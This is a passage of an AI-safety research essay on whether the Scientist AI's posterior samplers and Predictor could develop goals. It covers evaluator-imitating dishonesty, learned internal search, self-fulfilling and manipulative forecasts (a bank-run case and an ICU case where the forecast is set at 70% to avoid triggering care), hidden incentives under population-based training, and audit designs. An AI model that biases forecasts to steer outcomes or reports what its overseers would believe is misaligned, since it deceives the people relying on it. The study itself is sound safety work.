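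Neither failure gives the sampler a goal about the world. The coin agent learned a goal about its game because its position changed as it played and one position always came with the reward. A sampler trained on fixed data has no such outcome that it could learn to pursue instead of accuracy. A goal about the world could still persist through deceptive alignment, but the coin game is not an example of this, because the agent did not need to know it was in training.

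### Training that cannot distinguish two capable systems

Friedl and colleagues also prove that an AI may learn to report what its evaluators would believe instead of what it believes itself. In one of their examples, an engineer checks whether pieces of code are correct and uses the results to train a system to do the same. Even if every label is right, reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would conclude are both optimal strategies. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contains no such code.

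Their theorem concerns training that is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally on the training distributions. If the evaluator makes no errors on those distributions but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. The proof constructs such a system and shows that it is optimal in training. Much of the conclusion then follows from the assumption of indifference, which means that developers cannot rule out either this system or an honest one. The theorem shows that they cannot be certain the system will be honest, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely.

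Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. But in an appendix they limit the problem to systems that assert a single value, such as "the sun is shining", and exclude those that report probabilities. So the theorem about honesty does not directly cover the Predictor, though the more general lemma behind it seems to. The lemma applies to any training objective for which another objective has the same optimal outputs in training and very different ones elsewhere, and a loss on reported probabilities could be such an objective.

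Whether the lemma applies depends on how many of the possible queries training scores. If the loss scores every possible query and only the posterior has zero loss, any other Predictor will do worse somewhere, and the lemma doesn't apply. A real run scores only a sample of queries, so a Predictor could match the posterior on all of those and differ from it elsewhere. But gradient descent tends to find simple functions, so it is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit its data than others. The designers can therefore accept the lemma and still argue that honest networks are much more likely, but they need evidence about which networks training favors, and the uniqueness of the posterior doesn't provide it.

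The Scientist AI also needs a human evaluator less, but its training may rely on the inference machine's likelihood estimates, which can be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally will reproduce them. Similarly, if a sampler trained on consistently wrong scores, reducing its loss would bring it closer to the wrong distribution, although it would still have no preference about the world.

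### How to test whether the remaining errors serve a goal

Researchers could determine what kind of error remains by varying the readers' response while keeping the data the same. The GFlowNet experiments measured how large the errors were, but their tasks did not include readers who would act on the output. An experiment could start with a world small enough to calculate the exact posterior, as Atanackovic and Bengio did with graphs, and add a description of what readers will do with the answer.

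Suppose the sampler receives the same data under three descriptions of how a laboratory chooses a theory to fund. In the first, the laboratory funds the theory to which the sampler gives the highest probability; in the second, it picks a theory by lottery; in the third, it funds the theory to which the sampler gives the lowest probability. The exact posterior for theory 11 is 0.5 each time. A sampler that wanted theory 11 to get the money might report 0.6 under the first description and 0.5 under the second, and would have a reason to report much less than 0.5 under the third. If the mention of funding merely confused the sampler, it might also be wrong, but there would be little reason to expect its error to change direction when the funding rule was reversed. Researchers would have to repeat the test with many outcomes, because they would not know in advance which one a network might prefer.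 They would also have to include kinds of question that they had left out of training.

For larger problems, where nobody can calculate the posterior, researchers could use a measure that da Silva and colleagues propose in their paper on whether GFlowNets learn the right distribution. It takes a small batch of objects, rescales the network's probabilities and the true scores so that each set adds up to 1 within the batch, and compares them. Because of the rescaling, the calculation doesn't require Z. For a batch of theories 00 and 11, the scores give 11 a share of 80% and the coin-flipping sampler gives it 50%, so the error is 0.3. On two tasks where da Silva and colleagues could also calculate the full error, the measure ranked samplers in nearly the same order as the full error did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.90.

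A popular alternative compares the average score of a network's samples with the average score under the target distribution, and caps the result at 100%. Two types of GFlowNet that sampled from the wrong distribution got 100% on this measure, and a network trained with ordinary trajectory balance got between 81% and 97%. In the four-theory example, a sampler that always wrote 11 would also get 100%.

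The batch comparison would still need accurate scores, so researchers could not rely on likelihoods estimated by the network under test. If a bias affected one query in a million, they would also have to try about three million random queries for a 95% chance of encountering it. They would do better to search for queries where a wrong answer would have large effects, and to change the readers' response in each of those.

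## Whether accurate sampling requires search inside the network

Tests of a sampler's answers can show whether its errors serve a purpose, but not how the network computed the answers. One reason to suspect that a network searches when it builds theories bit by bit is that it must choose the first bit even though only finished theories have scores. If it could choose well only by trying out completions internally, every accurate sampler would have to be an inner optimizer.

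### Why the first bit depends on the whole theory

In the four-theory example, where 00, 01, 10 and 11 have scores of 1, 2, 1 and 4, the exact sampler writes 1 first with probability 5/8 because the names that begin with 1 have a combined score of 5 out of a total of 8. If new data raised the score of 10 from 1 to 9, the first-bit probability would have to rise to 13/16, even though only one theory's score had changed.

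*Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) sets out the condition that the flow into each partial object equals the flow out of it. One can therefore compute the flows by starting from the scores of the finished theories and adding backwards to the empty object. But with 300-bit theories, each option for the first bit has 2²⁹⁹ completions, so no network can do the whole sum.

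A chess player also looks ahead, but only to find the best move, whereas a sampler needs the total score of all the theories each choice leads to. Suppose one first bit leads to a single theory with a score of 4, and the other leads to 1,000 theories with a score of 1 each. A system that maximized the score would choose the first bit, while an exact sampler would choose the second 99.6% of the time. Searching for the single best theory would give a sampler the wrong probabilities in this case. Search would help much more when a few theories dominate the posterior, because their scores would make up nearly the whole total.

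### Ways to estimate the total without searching

A network can learn the totals during training and recall them later. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) shows that evaluating a policy that chooses every step at random can give the correct flows. In the example, a name that begins with 1 has two possible completions, and random completions score 2.5 on average, so the total is 5. Random completions after a 0 average 1.5, for a total of 3. The paper builds the correction for the number of options into the reward.

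Learning an average is an ordinary prediction problem. Each time training scores a completion, it can move the network's estimate a little closer to that score. Reinforcement learning usually alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving the policy, but this method needs only the estimation step. A network that had learned the totals could output 5/8 at run time without considering any completions. The method is harder to use in a large space, where almost all random completions score close to zero and the few with higher scores rarely appear in a sample.

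Some scores also require less look-ahead than others. If theory 11 had a score of 2 instead of 4, a second bit of 1 would double the score whatever the first bit was, so the network could choose the first bit correctly while ignoring the second. With the original scores, a second bit of 1 doubles the score after a 0 and quadruples it after a 1, so the first choice has to take the second into account. Scientific theories probably contain many such interactions, since an assumption may be useful only in combination with others. But a network may recognize familiar combinations without working through the consequences each time, as an experienced chess player recognizes a strong position.

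These shortcuts work best when the posterior is fixed or the questions resemble those in training. A network for amortized inference receives new data with each question, so it has to compute the totals from its input. It might do this with a learned formula, a search, or a mixture of the two. No theorem establishes which of these training will produce, so the best evidence comes from studies of trained networks.

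### Networks trained to infer

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to carry out steps of gradient descent during a run. They trained small transformers to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Suppose the examples are that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and the rule has the form "multiply by *w*". Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error with a step size of 0.2 gives

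*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. One can get the same answer by weighting the two known outputs by 0.6 and 1.2 and adding them, since 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, computes weighted sums of this kind.

A transformer that repeated such steps over several layers would fit the definition of an inner optimizer, with the fit to the examples as its objective. But "optimizer" may mean little here, since each step is just a weighted sum. The evidence was mainly a close match between trained networks and a construction that performs gradient descent, so it is more correlational than causal. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also point out that such work uses simple tasks that a single algorithm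 can solve.

Prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, are closer to the Scientist AI's Predictor. The training program draws an artificial dataset from a prior, shows the network part of it, and trains the network to predict the rest. As *α-PFN* (2026) explains, the network learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction, averaged over the posterior, with a single pass through the network. Its weights do not change when it receives a new dataset. The network is trained on the probability it gives to the correct answer, so this is training by inference, with no reward for action.

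This success shows that a network can approximate some Bayesian averages without an external search. The network could still search internally, because a single pass goes through many layers and each could carry out one step of a search. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven such networks points on a wave. They then read off the wave's frequency with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on a network's internal values. The probes explained at least 95% of the variation in frequency. In an untrained copy of one network, a linear probe explained only 18%.

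A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran a causal test called activation patching. For each of 50 pairs of waves, they copied some of the network's internal values from its run on one wave into its run on the other. In a six-layer network, copying the values after the first layer was enough to move the prediction almost completely to the wave they came from. The later layers maintained the information about frequency but did not build it.

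This is hard to reconcile with a long search through candidate frequencies, one layer at a time. But a single layer can compare many possibilities in parallel, and Sharma and colleagues did not determine how attention computed the frequency. Their linear probe also did much worse on waves with two components, explaining only half the variation in their frequencies and amplitudes. These networks output a prediction directly, so they never have to choose the first bit of a long theory.

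### Planning in Sokoban and chess

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone. Its designers had not given it a search algorithm or a model of the game, but its network had memory and made three internal passes before each move.

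Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that was blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, which gave it extra computation.

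The researchers then changed the agent's plans in 200 specially designed versions of the puzzle, where it could take a short or a long path and normally took the short one. They added the internal pattern for "will never step here" along the short path and a pattern pointing toward the long one. With these changes in the last layer, the agent took the long path and still solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 versions, the same method redirected a box 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. This is strong causal evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan.

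Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm from the weights of a similar agent. Particular channels in its memory store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and learned connections extend the route one square at a time. They found that when a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore produce a search with a form of backtracking. Sokoban strongly favors such a search, since each level is new and mistakes are often irreversible.

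Both agents learned from reward, so they don't show whether training without reward can have the same result. The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides some evidence that it can. The engine combines this network with a separate search program, but Jenner and colleagues examined the network alone. The version they examined had been trained to imitate searches by an earlier version of the engine. It learned to predict what share of each search had gone to each possible move. A posterior sampler has a similar task, because it also learns to output a distribution that would otherwise take a long calculation to produce.

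Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. When they patched the internal values on the square where the third move (the same player's second) would end, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square where the first move ends and any squares the researchers had altered in the input. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

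The patching is causal evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it runs a full search. Jenner and colleagues tested one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers alternatives and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

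Even a network that looks ahead correctly may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the same chess network preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers increasingly favored safe moves, and the correct moves were mostly sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to reduce the influence of an opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

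Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that generates the training data, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the mistakes. They think a preference for safe moves, which worked well in ordinary positions, carried over to unusual ones. A posterior sampler could similarly contain both a search and a set of habits, and its errors could come from the habits even if the search had found the right answer.

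### Planning in language models

Language models learn first by imitation and then, usually, from reward. Rhyming couplets are a convenient way to test whether they plan, because the second line must end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes at the line break, before it writes the second line. They also altered these representations, which changed what the model wrote, so the evidence was causal.

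Later experiments suggest that not all models plan at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions did. This result alone is not enough to conclude that all three models planned their rhymes at the line break.

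Patching gave a different result. When Ma and Rui replaced the internal values at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model they tested. Those models used the last word of the first line throughout, so they could compute a rhyme from it near the end of the second line and did not have to represent the ending before then.

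A sampler cannot postpone its first bit in this way when the bits interact. The closest equivalent in a poem is backward planning, in which the model chooses the middle of the line to prepare for the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, steering the internal representation of the rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. But a model given those altered words without steering still produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The altered words therefore did little to commit the model to the new rhyme, and the paper concludes that strong backward planning is lacking.

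*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, when they write rhymes and answer questions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan and where in the network to look for it. The safest conclusion to apply to a posterior sampler is that language models sometimes prepare for later output but can often manage without it.

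### What is known about GFlowNets

The Sokoban results are relevant to GFlowNets because training a GFlowNet can be written as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) extended this equivalence to objects that can be constructed along more than one path, and trained samplers with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the four-theory example, this version of reinforcement learning assigns a value of log 5 to having written a 1, so both methods create the same pressure to predict what comes later.

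The equivalence determines which outputs are optimal, but not which algorithm a network will use to produce them. The Sokoban agent needs only one good route, so it loses nothing by ignoring every route but the best. A sampler has to preserve the right proportions among many theories, and it would have a large loss if it ignored all but the best one. Training may therefore favor estimating totals over searching for the single best theory.

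Researchers have published little about the internals of trained GFlowNets, and nobody appears to have tested one for look-ahead. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) examined SynFlowNet, which builds molecules through a sequence of known chemical reactions. They analyzed its internal values for 32,054 molecules and found that simple probes could recover properties such as size and drug-likeness.

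The same probes worked almost as well on an untrained network. For drug-likeness, they explained 58.6% of the variation in the trained network and 58.1% in the untrained one. Training added at most 3.6 percentage points for any of the 11 properties. The probes could get the information from the network's structure and the description of the molecule, so they showed almost nothing about what training had achieved. A S and colleagues point out that none of their probes tested how the network chose its next step.

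They also translated the 256 internal values for each molecule into a description with 1,024 possible features, removed individual features and measured how the probes' predictions changed. This changed only the probes' input. They could not intervene on the process that builds molecules because the trained weights no longer existed, so the study is not evidence for or against planning.

Other tools show a GFlowNet's external behavior. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) displays the objects a network samples, the paths it takes and the probabilities of its steps. This can help developers find regions that training has covered poorly. But the displays would look the same for a network that searched and one that had memorized the correct probabilities.

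### An experiment that could decide the question

The most direct test would be to train the same architecture on the same task twice, once to maximize the score and once to sample in proportion to it, using trajectory balance. The task should be small enough to calculate every total exactly, but varied enough that the network cannot memorize the answers. For example, the network could build a route through a new map each time. Some prizes would be behind locked doors, so the value of picking up a key early would depend on what the route could reach later.

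A recurrent network like the Sokoban agent's would be a good choice, because researchers already know how to look for plans in it and can give it extra time to compute. They should train each version from several random starts and keep untrained copies for comparison. A third version, trained with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, would also be useful. It would have the same target distribution as the trajectory balance version, so any difference between the two would have to come from the training method.

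The Sokoban probes would need changes because they predict what the agent will do later. A sampler's later steps depend on random draws that have not yet happened, so even a sampler that looked ahead perfectly could not know which route it would take. Researchers should instead look for representations of several candidate routes and of the total score of the routes reachable through each next step. Both networks would be looking ahead if the sampler represented these totals while the score-maximizing network represented only the best route.

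Next, researchers would change the scores in the input and see whether the first step changed correctly. In the four-theory example, they could raise the score of theory 01 from 2 to 5. The total score would rise from 8 to 11, and theory 01 would replace theory 11 as the best.

| Network | Probability of writing 1 first, original scores | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler that computes totals from its input | 5/8 | 5/11 |
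| Sampler that recalls fixed probabilities | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Score maximizer that plans from its input | 1 | 0 |
| Score maximizer that recalls a fixed choice | 1 | 1 |

A correct response would rule out fixed probabilities, but either a search or a learned formula for the totals could produce it. Researchers could distinguish the two by intervening on one candidate inside the network. If the sampler considered theories individually, erasing its representation of 11 should leave scores of 1, 2 and 1, and the probability of writing 1 first should fall from 5/8 to 1/4. A network that had learned only a general formula might have no such representation to erase. Researchers could also test larger maps and longer thinking times. Extra computation should usually help a search more than a formula on maps where early and late choices interact strongly.

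If both the sampler and the score maximizer compared candidate routes, and interventions confirmed that they used the comparison, replacing reward with a posterior target would not be enough to prevent internal search. If only the score maximizer did so, across several random starts and on maps where the sampler was equally accurate, the designers would have their first direct evidence that the target affects the algorithm as well as the answers.

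## Whether training ever rewards effects on the outside world

Training could teach a network to rank answers by the effects they would have, if it rewarded the network for doing so. The Scientist AI's designers rely on consequence invariance to prevent this. People can read, run and alter the training program, so they can test it for this property more thoroughly than they can test most claims about what a network wants.

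### Two conditions on training

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by the AI-safety organization FAR.AI, Bengio gave two conditions for such training. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.) First, the network must have no two-way interaction with the world during training. It may learn from data about the world, but it may not release forecasts, observe the results and learn from its errors. Second, training must not reward the network for interaction it anticipates. Even a network with no outside contact could model how people would respond to a biased forecast, and training must not favor the bias on the grounds that it would make later errors smaller.

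Records can show whether actual interaction took place. If the dataset was complete before training began, and no output left the computer until training ended, the network's answers could not have affected its data. Anticipated interaction leaves no such record because it happens inside the calculation. The 2026 Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, so the training program may have to simulate people reacting to them.

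The marker on the number line shows how credit could leak in. The forecast probability *q* of a step up becomes the actual probability *r*, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. The average loss is −*r* log *q* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*), and its slope with respect to the forecast has two parts:

slope = (*q* − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) + (rate at which *r* changes with *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/*q*)

The first part rewards accuracy and is zero when the forecast is correct. The second rewards changing the world to make it easier to predict. A forecast of 0.6 is correct once made, so the first part is zero. The second part is −0.41, so gradient descent raises the forecast until it reaches 3/4. At 3/4 the marker is more predictable, and the average loss is 0.56, compared with 0.69 at even odds.

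The training program can remove the second part by treating the simulated reaction as a constant when it computes the gradient. Bengio and colleagues require that no signal flow back through a released prediction into the network that made it. But one missing instruction in the code would restore the second part. A network could also calculate the second part itself, by searching over possible forecasts and estimating how accurate each would be, and inspecting the training code would not reveal this. Bengio thinks a reasonable training procedure can meet both conditions. This seems right for the training program, but it does not rule out such a search inside the network.

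### Self-fulfilling forecasts

For the bank whose survival depends on the published forecast, a 5% forecast of failure and a 90% forecast would each be accurate once published. The expected loss is 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.33 for the 90% forecast, so a forecaster that cared only about accuracy would publish 5% and keep the bank open. If a panic made failure 99% likely instead of 90%, the expected loss of the 99% forecast would be only 0.06, and the same forecaster would publish it and cause the run on the bank.

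In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes discuss this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects a prediction would have when choosing what to predict. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one prediction is valid. A consequence-aware oracle considers these effects and can choose among self-fulfilling predictions.

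Historical data cannot distinguish the two oracles, because the data include no cases in which an oracle's prediction affected the outcome. Both oracles could fit all the data perfectly and then behave differently once people started reading their answers. Rubi and Johannes thought complete consequence-blindness was unlikely to arise by default, and did not know how to train for it.

The 2025 design asks what would happen if nobody read the answer, but this helps less than one might expect. Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle to someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows the fight is imaginary but may still choose an answer to impress the friends. They also describe two companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes its own forecast will stay hidden but takes into account that people will read the other's. If each keeps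 adjusting to the other, they can settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts.

In the 2026 design, the code around the Predictor chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects the result, and adding the outcomes to the dataset. The training data would then include the kind of examples that Rubi and Johannes found missing. A consequence-aware network could answer the toy questions correctly and still bias its answers where the consequences were larger, but training would at least oppose the bias in some cases.

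### Accuracy scores that reward manipulation

Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care.

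| Forecast risk of death | Extra care | Actual risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 1.86 |
| 20% | No | 90% | 1.47 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.44 |

Under ordinary gradient descent, the forecast would follow the last patients' results and swing back and forth across the threshold. A system that chose forecasts for their expected accuracy would instead settle on 70%. The code around the 2026 Predictor poses the same danger, because when no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow it to publish the one that comes closest, which here is also 70%. The code therefore needs an explicit rule about harm as well as one about consistency.

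The hospital could instead ask for the risk with care and the risk without it. If the predictor gave accurate forecasts of 20% and 90%, the hospital would provide care, and the predictor's expected loss would be 0.50. If the predictor gave a false forecast of 95% with care, the hospital would withhold care, and the expected loss would be only 0.33. The false forecast would not be scored, because nobody would find out what would have happened with care. Only the accurate 90% forecast would be.

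Hudson proves that competition can remove this incentive. Two or more predictors answer the same questions, and each is scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so no score changes. Suppose one predictor reports the true probability for care, the other reports 95%, and the hospital uses the more favorable forecast for each option. The hospital then provides care, and the expected loss is 0.50 for the honest predictor and 2.41 for the other. If both had misreported, either could have improved its score by reporting the true probability. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form works, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

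Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately passed the gradient through a forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed for zero-sum scores, their accuracy rose both for the chosen action and across all the actions.

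Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Blocking the gradient through the decision, which amounts to training on historical data, reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further. This is mildly encouraging for the plan to build early guardrails from existing models, since training without rewards for influence can weaken a learned habit of influence. But the models were tiny, and the manipulation could be observed and corrected on every query during training.

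Hudson lists four ways a model might learn to exploit its influence even if its developers do not intend to pass gradients through outcomes. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. A selection process other than gradient descent might favor exploiting influence. The model might generalize from historical data to exploiting its influence, or its developers might not use gradient updates at all. The ban on training signals that depend on consequences deals with selection inside a training run. It does not stop a network from searching for the best-scoring forecast or determine how the network generalizes.

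### Incentives that gradient descent ignores

Selection can matter even when the loss, the data and the network stay the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a very small prediction problem. In each round, the predictor guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for the current round is zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number is exactly zero if the predictor guessed more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, and varies otherwise.

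Suppose the first number's variance is also 1 when it varies. A predictor that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. One that guesses just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its error there, but it removes the error on the first number by making its own future easier to predict, so its total is only 1.25.

Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. Each update treats the current state as fixed and moves both guesses toward zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many predictors in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, then slightly changes every predictor's settings. This could produce high rates of manipulation, even though it compared predictors only on the last round of each interval. A predictor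 that guessed above 0.5 in that round had probably done the same in the round before, so its error was low and the program copied it.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner would not learn to act on it, however much training it received. In their test, learners trained by gradient descent did not act on the incentive, but those trained with population-based training did. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent played each round against its own previous move and was supposed to value only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, sometimes learned to cooperate with their future selves anyway. An engineer could therefore cause a system to act on a hidden incentive by changing the learning algorithm, without intending to change what the system pursues.

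Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from its own manipulation. This worked in the small tests but not as well in a simulated news service, where recommenders chosen by population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than others. A fixed dataset protects better because it removes the learner's opportunity to influence later data, whereas moving learners between environments is meant to hide the incentive.

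The 2026 design forbids choosing among saved versions of the network by their results in use, but a laboratory also makes choices between training runs. Suppose it released several Predictors each year and based the next year's designs on whichever had forecast best in use. No single run would break the rule, yet the series of runs would resemble population-based training. The selection pressure would be weak, because choosing the best of eight versions supplies only three bits of information and copying a design passes on less than copying the weights. It would be stronger if each new Predictor started from the previous winner's weights.

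### Feedback inside the computer

A posterior sampler can influence its own training without contact with the outside world. A GFlowNet draws many of its training paths from its own policy, so its current weights determine which theories it trains on. Trajectory balance doesn't reward it for sampling easy theories, because each update treats the path as fixed and corrects the flow along it. But if a program kept whichever version had the lowest average loss on its own samples, it would favor the collapsed sampler that always writes 01. The developers can prevent this by comparing all versions on the same set of theories.

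Errors in the scores are harder to prevent, because the inference machine may have to estimate the likelihoods behind them. Suppose one good theory has a weight of 1 and a million bad ones have weights of 0.000000001 each. The bad theories have a total weight of 0.001, which is about 0.1% of the posterior. If the estimator overrates 1% of them by a factor of 10,000, the total weight of that 1% rises from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the bad theories' share of the posterior rises to about 9%.

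Underrating another 1% of the bad theories by the same factor would not cancel this error, because their weight was already negligible. A system that reported only the highest-scoring theory would still report the good one, since each overrated theory has an estimated weight of only 0.00001. The sampler goes wrong because it draws theories in proportion to their estimated weights, so thousands of small errors add up. Its samples concentrate on theories that the score overrates, even though it has no goal, and a perfectly trained sampler would do the same.

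Repeated joint training could correct such errors or reinforce them, depending on what the estimator learns from. The overrated theories should make up about one sample in 100,000, but they now make up one in eleven. If the program calculates the exact likelihoods of some sampled theories, it will therefore find the errors quickly and can train the estimator to fix them. But if the estimator learns mainly from examples that the sampled theories generate, or from its own earlier estimates, the theories it overrates would supply more of its training data, which could lead it to overrate them further.

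If each round of joint training halved the total weight of the overrated theories, their share would fall from 9% to 0.7% after four rounds. If each round doubled it, their share would rise to 62%. These factors are invented, and the real one would depend on how often the program had enough compute for an exact calculation. In either case, the program has few chances to correct the weights of underrated theories, because the sampler rarely draws them.

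The 2026 design has a similar loop, because the Explainer and the Predictor both learn from how well their joint explanation of a record works. If the Predictor misinterprets a statement, Bengio and colleagues expect that statement to fit badly with paraphrases, measurements and other evidence, which should lower its probability. But if a network supplies part of its own score, the posterior may no longer be the only minimum of the loss, even if training ignores consequences entirely. A set of mistakes that support one another might have the lowest loss.

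This kind of feedback favors theories that the estimator overrates, regardless of what would happen if people believed them, so it does not reward effects on the world. But it could amplify a small bias that arose for another reason, including one that served an inner optimizer's goal.

Three changes to training would affect the loop in different ways:

- **A fixed dataset** of observations stops the network from influencing its evidence. It does not stop the loop, because the sampler still generates the theories and the estimator still scores them.
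- **Off-policy training**, which draws construction paths from some source other than the sampler's current policy, can include theories that the sampler neglects. It does not correct their scores, so a better-trained sampler would just reproduce the 9% more exactly.
- **A frozen scorer** stops the errors from growing but also from shrinking. Developers could freeze it for one stage of training, check a sample of theories by exact calculation, retrain it on the results and freeze it again.

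### An audit of the training pipeline

Auditors could learn more about consequence invariance by running the training program under altered conditions, starting at a small scale, than by studying a network's answers.

To check whether training actually interacts with the outside world, researchers could train two networks with the same starting weights, data and random numbers. In one run, they would discard the outputs. In the other, a program would act on the outputs in a simulated world, where it might move prices or change what people write. With hardware settings that make calculations exactly repeatable, the final weights should be identical, and any difference would mean that something from the simulated world had entered training.

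To check whether training gives credit for anticipated interaction, auditors could reverse the marker's simulated response during training, so that forecasting a step up makes a step down more likely. The Predictor's estimates of what follows each forecast should change, but the part of the gradient that passes through the reaction should be exactly zero before and after the reversal. Auditors can measure this part separately with software that computes gradients.

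The formal definition suggests another test. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two invented laboratories gets a budget, and the data treat the two identically. Auditors could take a partly trained Predictor, make a copy with the laboratories' roles exchanged, and apply the same update to both. The two updated networks should still be mirror images. A training signal that favored funding for one laboratory would break the symmetry. The auditors should also deliberately add a slight reward of this kind, because a test that missed it would offer little assurance. Passing would show only that the updates preserve the symmetries the auditors planted. A consequence-aware network would also pass if it had learned nothing from rewards for influence.

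Auditors should separately check the rule for choosing saved versions. They could apply it to several Predictors that perform equally well on the fixed data, attach invented records of their success after deployment, and see whether the records change which one is chosen. They should also find out what results the developers had seen when making decisions between runs, and whether success after deployment influenced those decisions.

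To test the loop between sampler and scorer, auditors would need a small world in which they could calculate every score. They could multiply the estimated scores of 1% of the bad theories by 10,000, resume joint training and track those theories' share of the samples. If the share fell back toward its correct value, the exact calculations would be correcting errors faster than the loop reinforced them. If the share grew, the pipeline could pass every test for consequence invariance and still move away from the posterior.

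## Whether goal-directed networks are rare among those training can reach

Even if training never rewards effects on the world, it could produce a network with a goal by accident. The Scientist AI's designers think this is extremely unlikely because such networks are rare. Their bound on dangerous Predictors is the share of such networks at the start of training, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, so the bound depends on their arguments for expecting both to be small.

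### The volume argument

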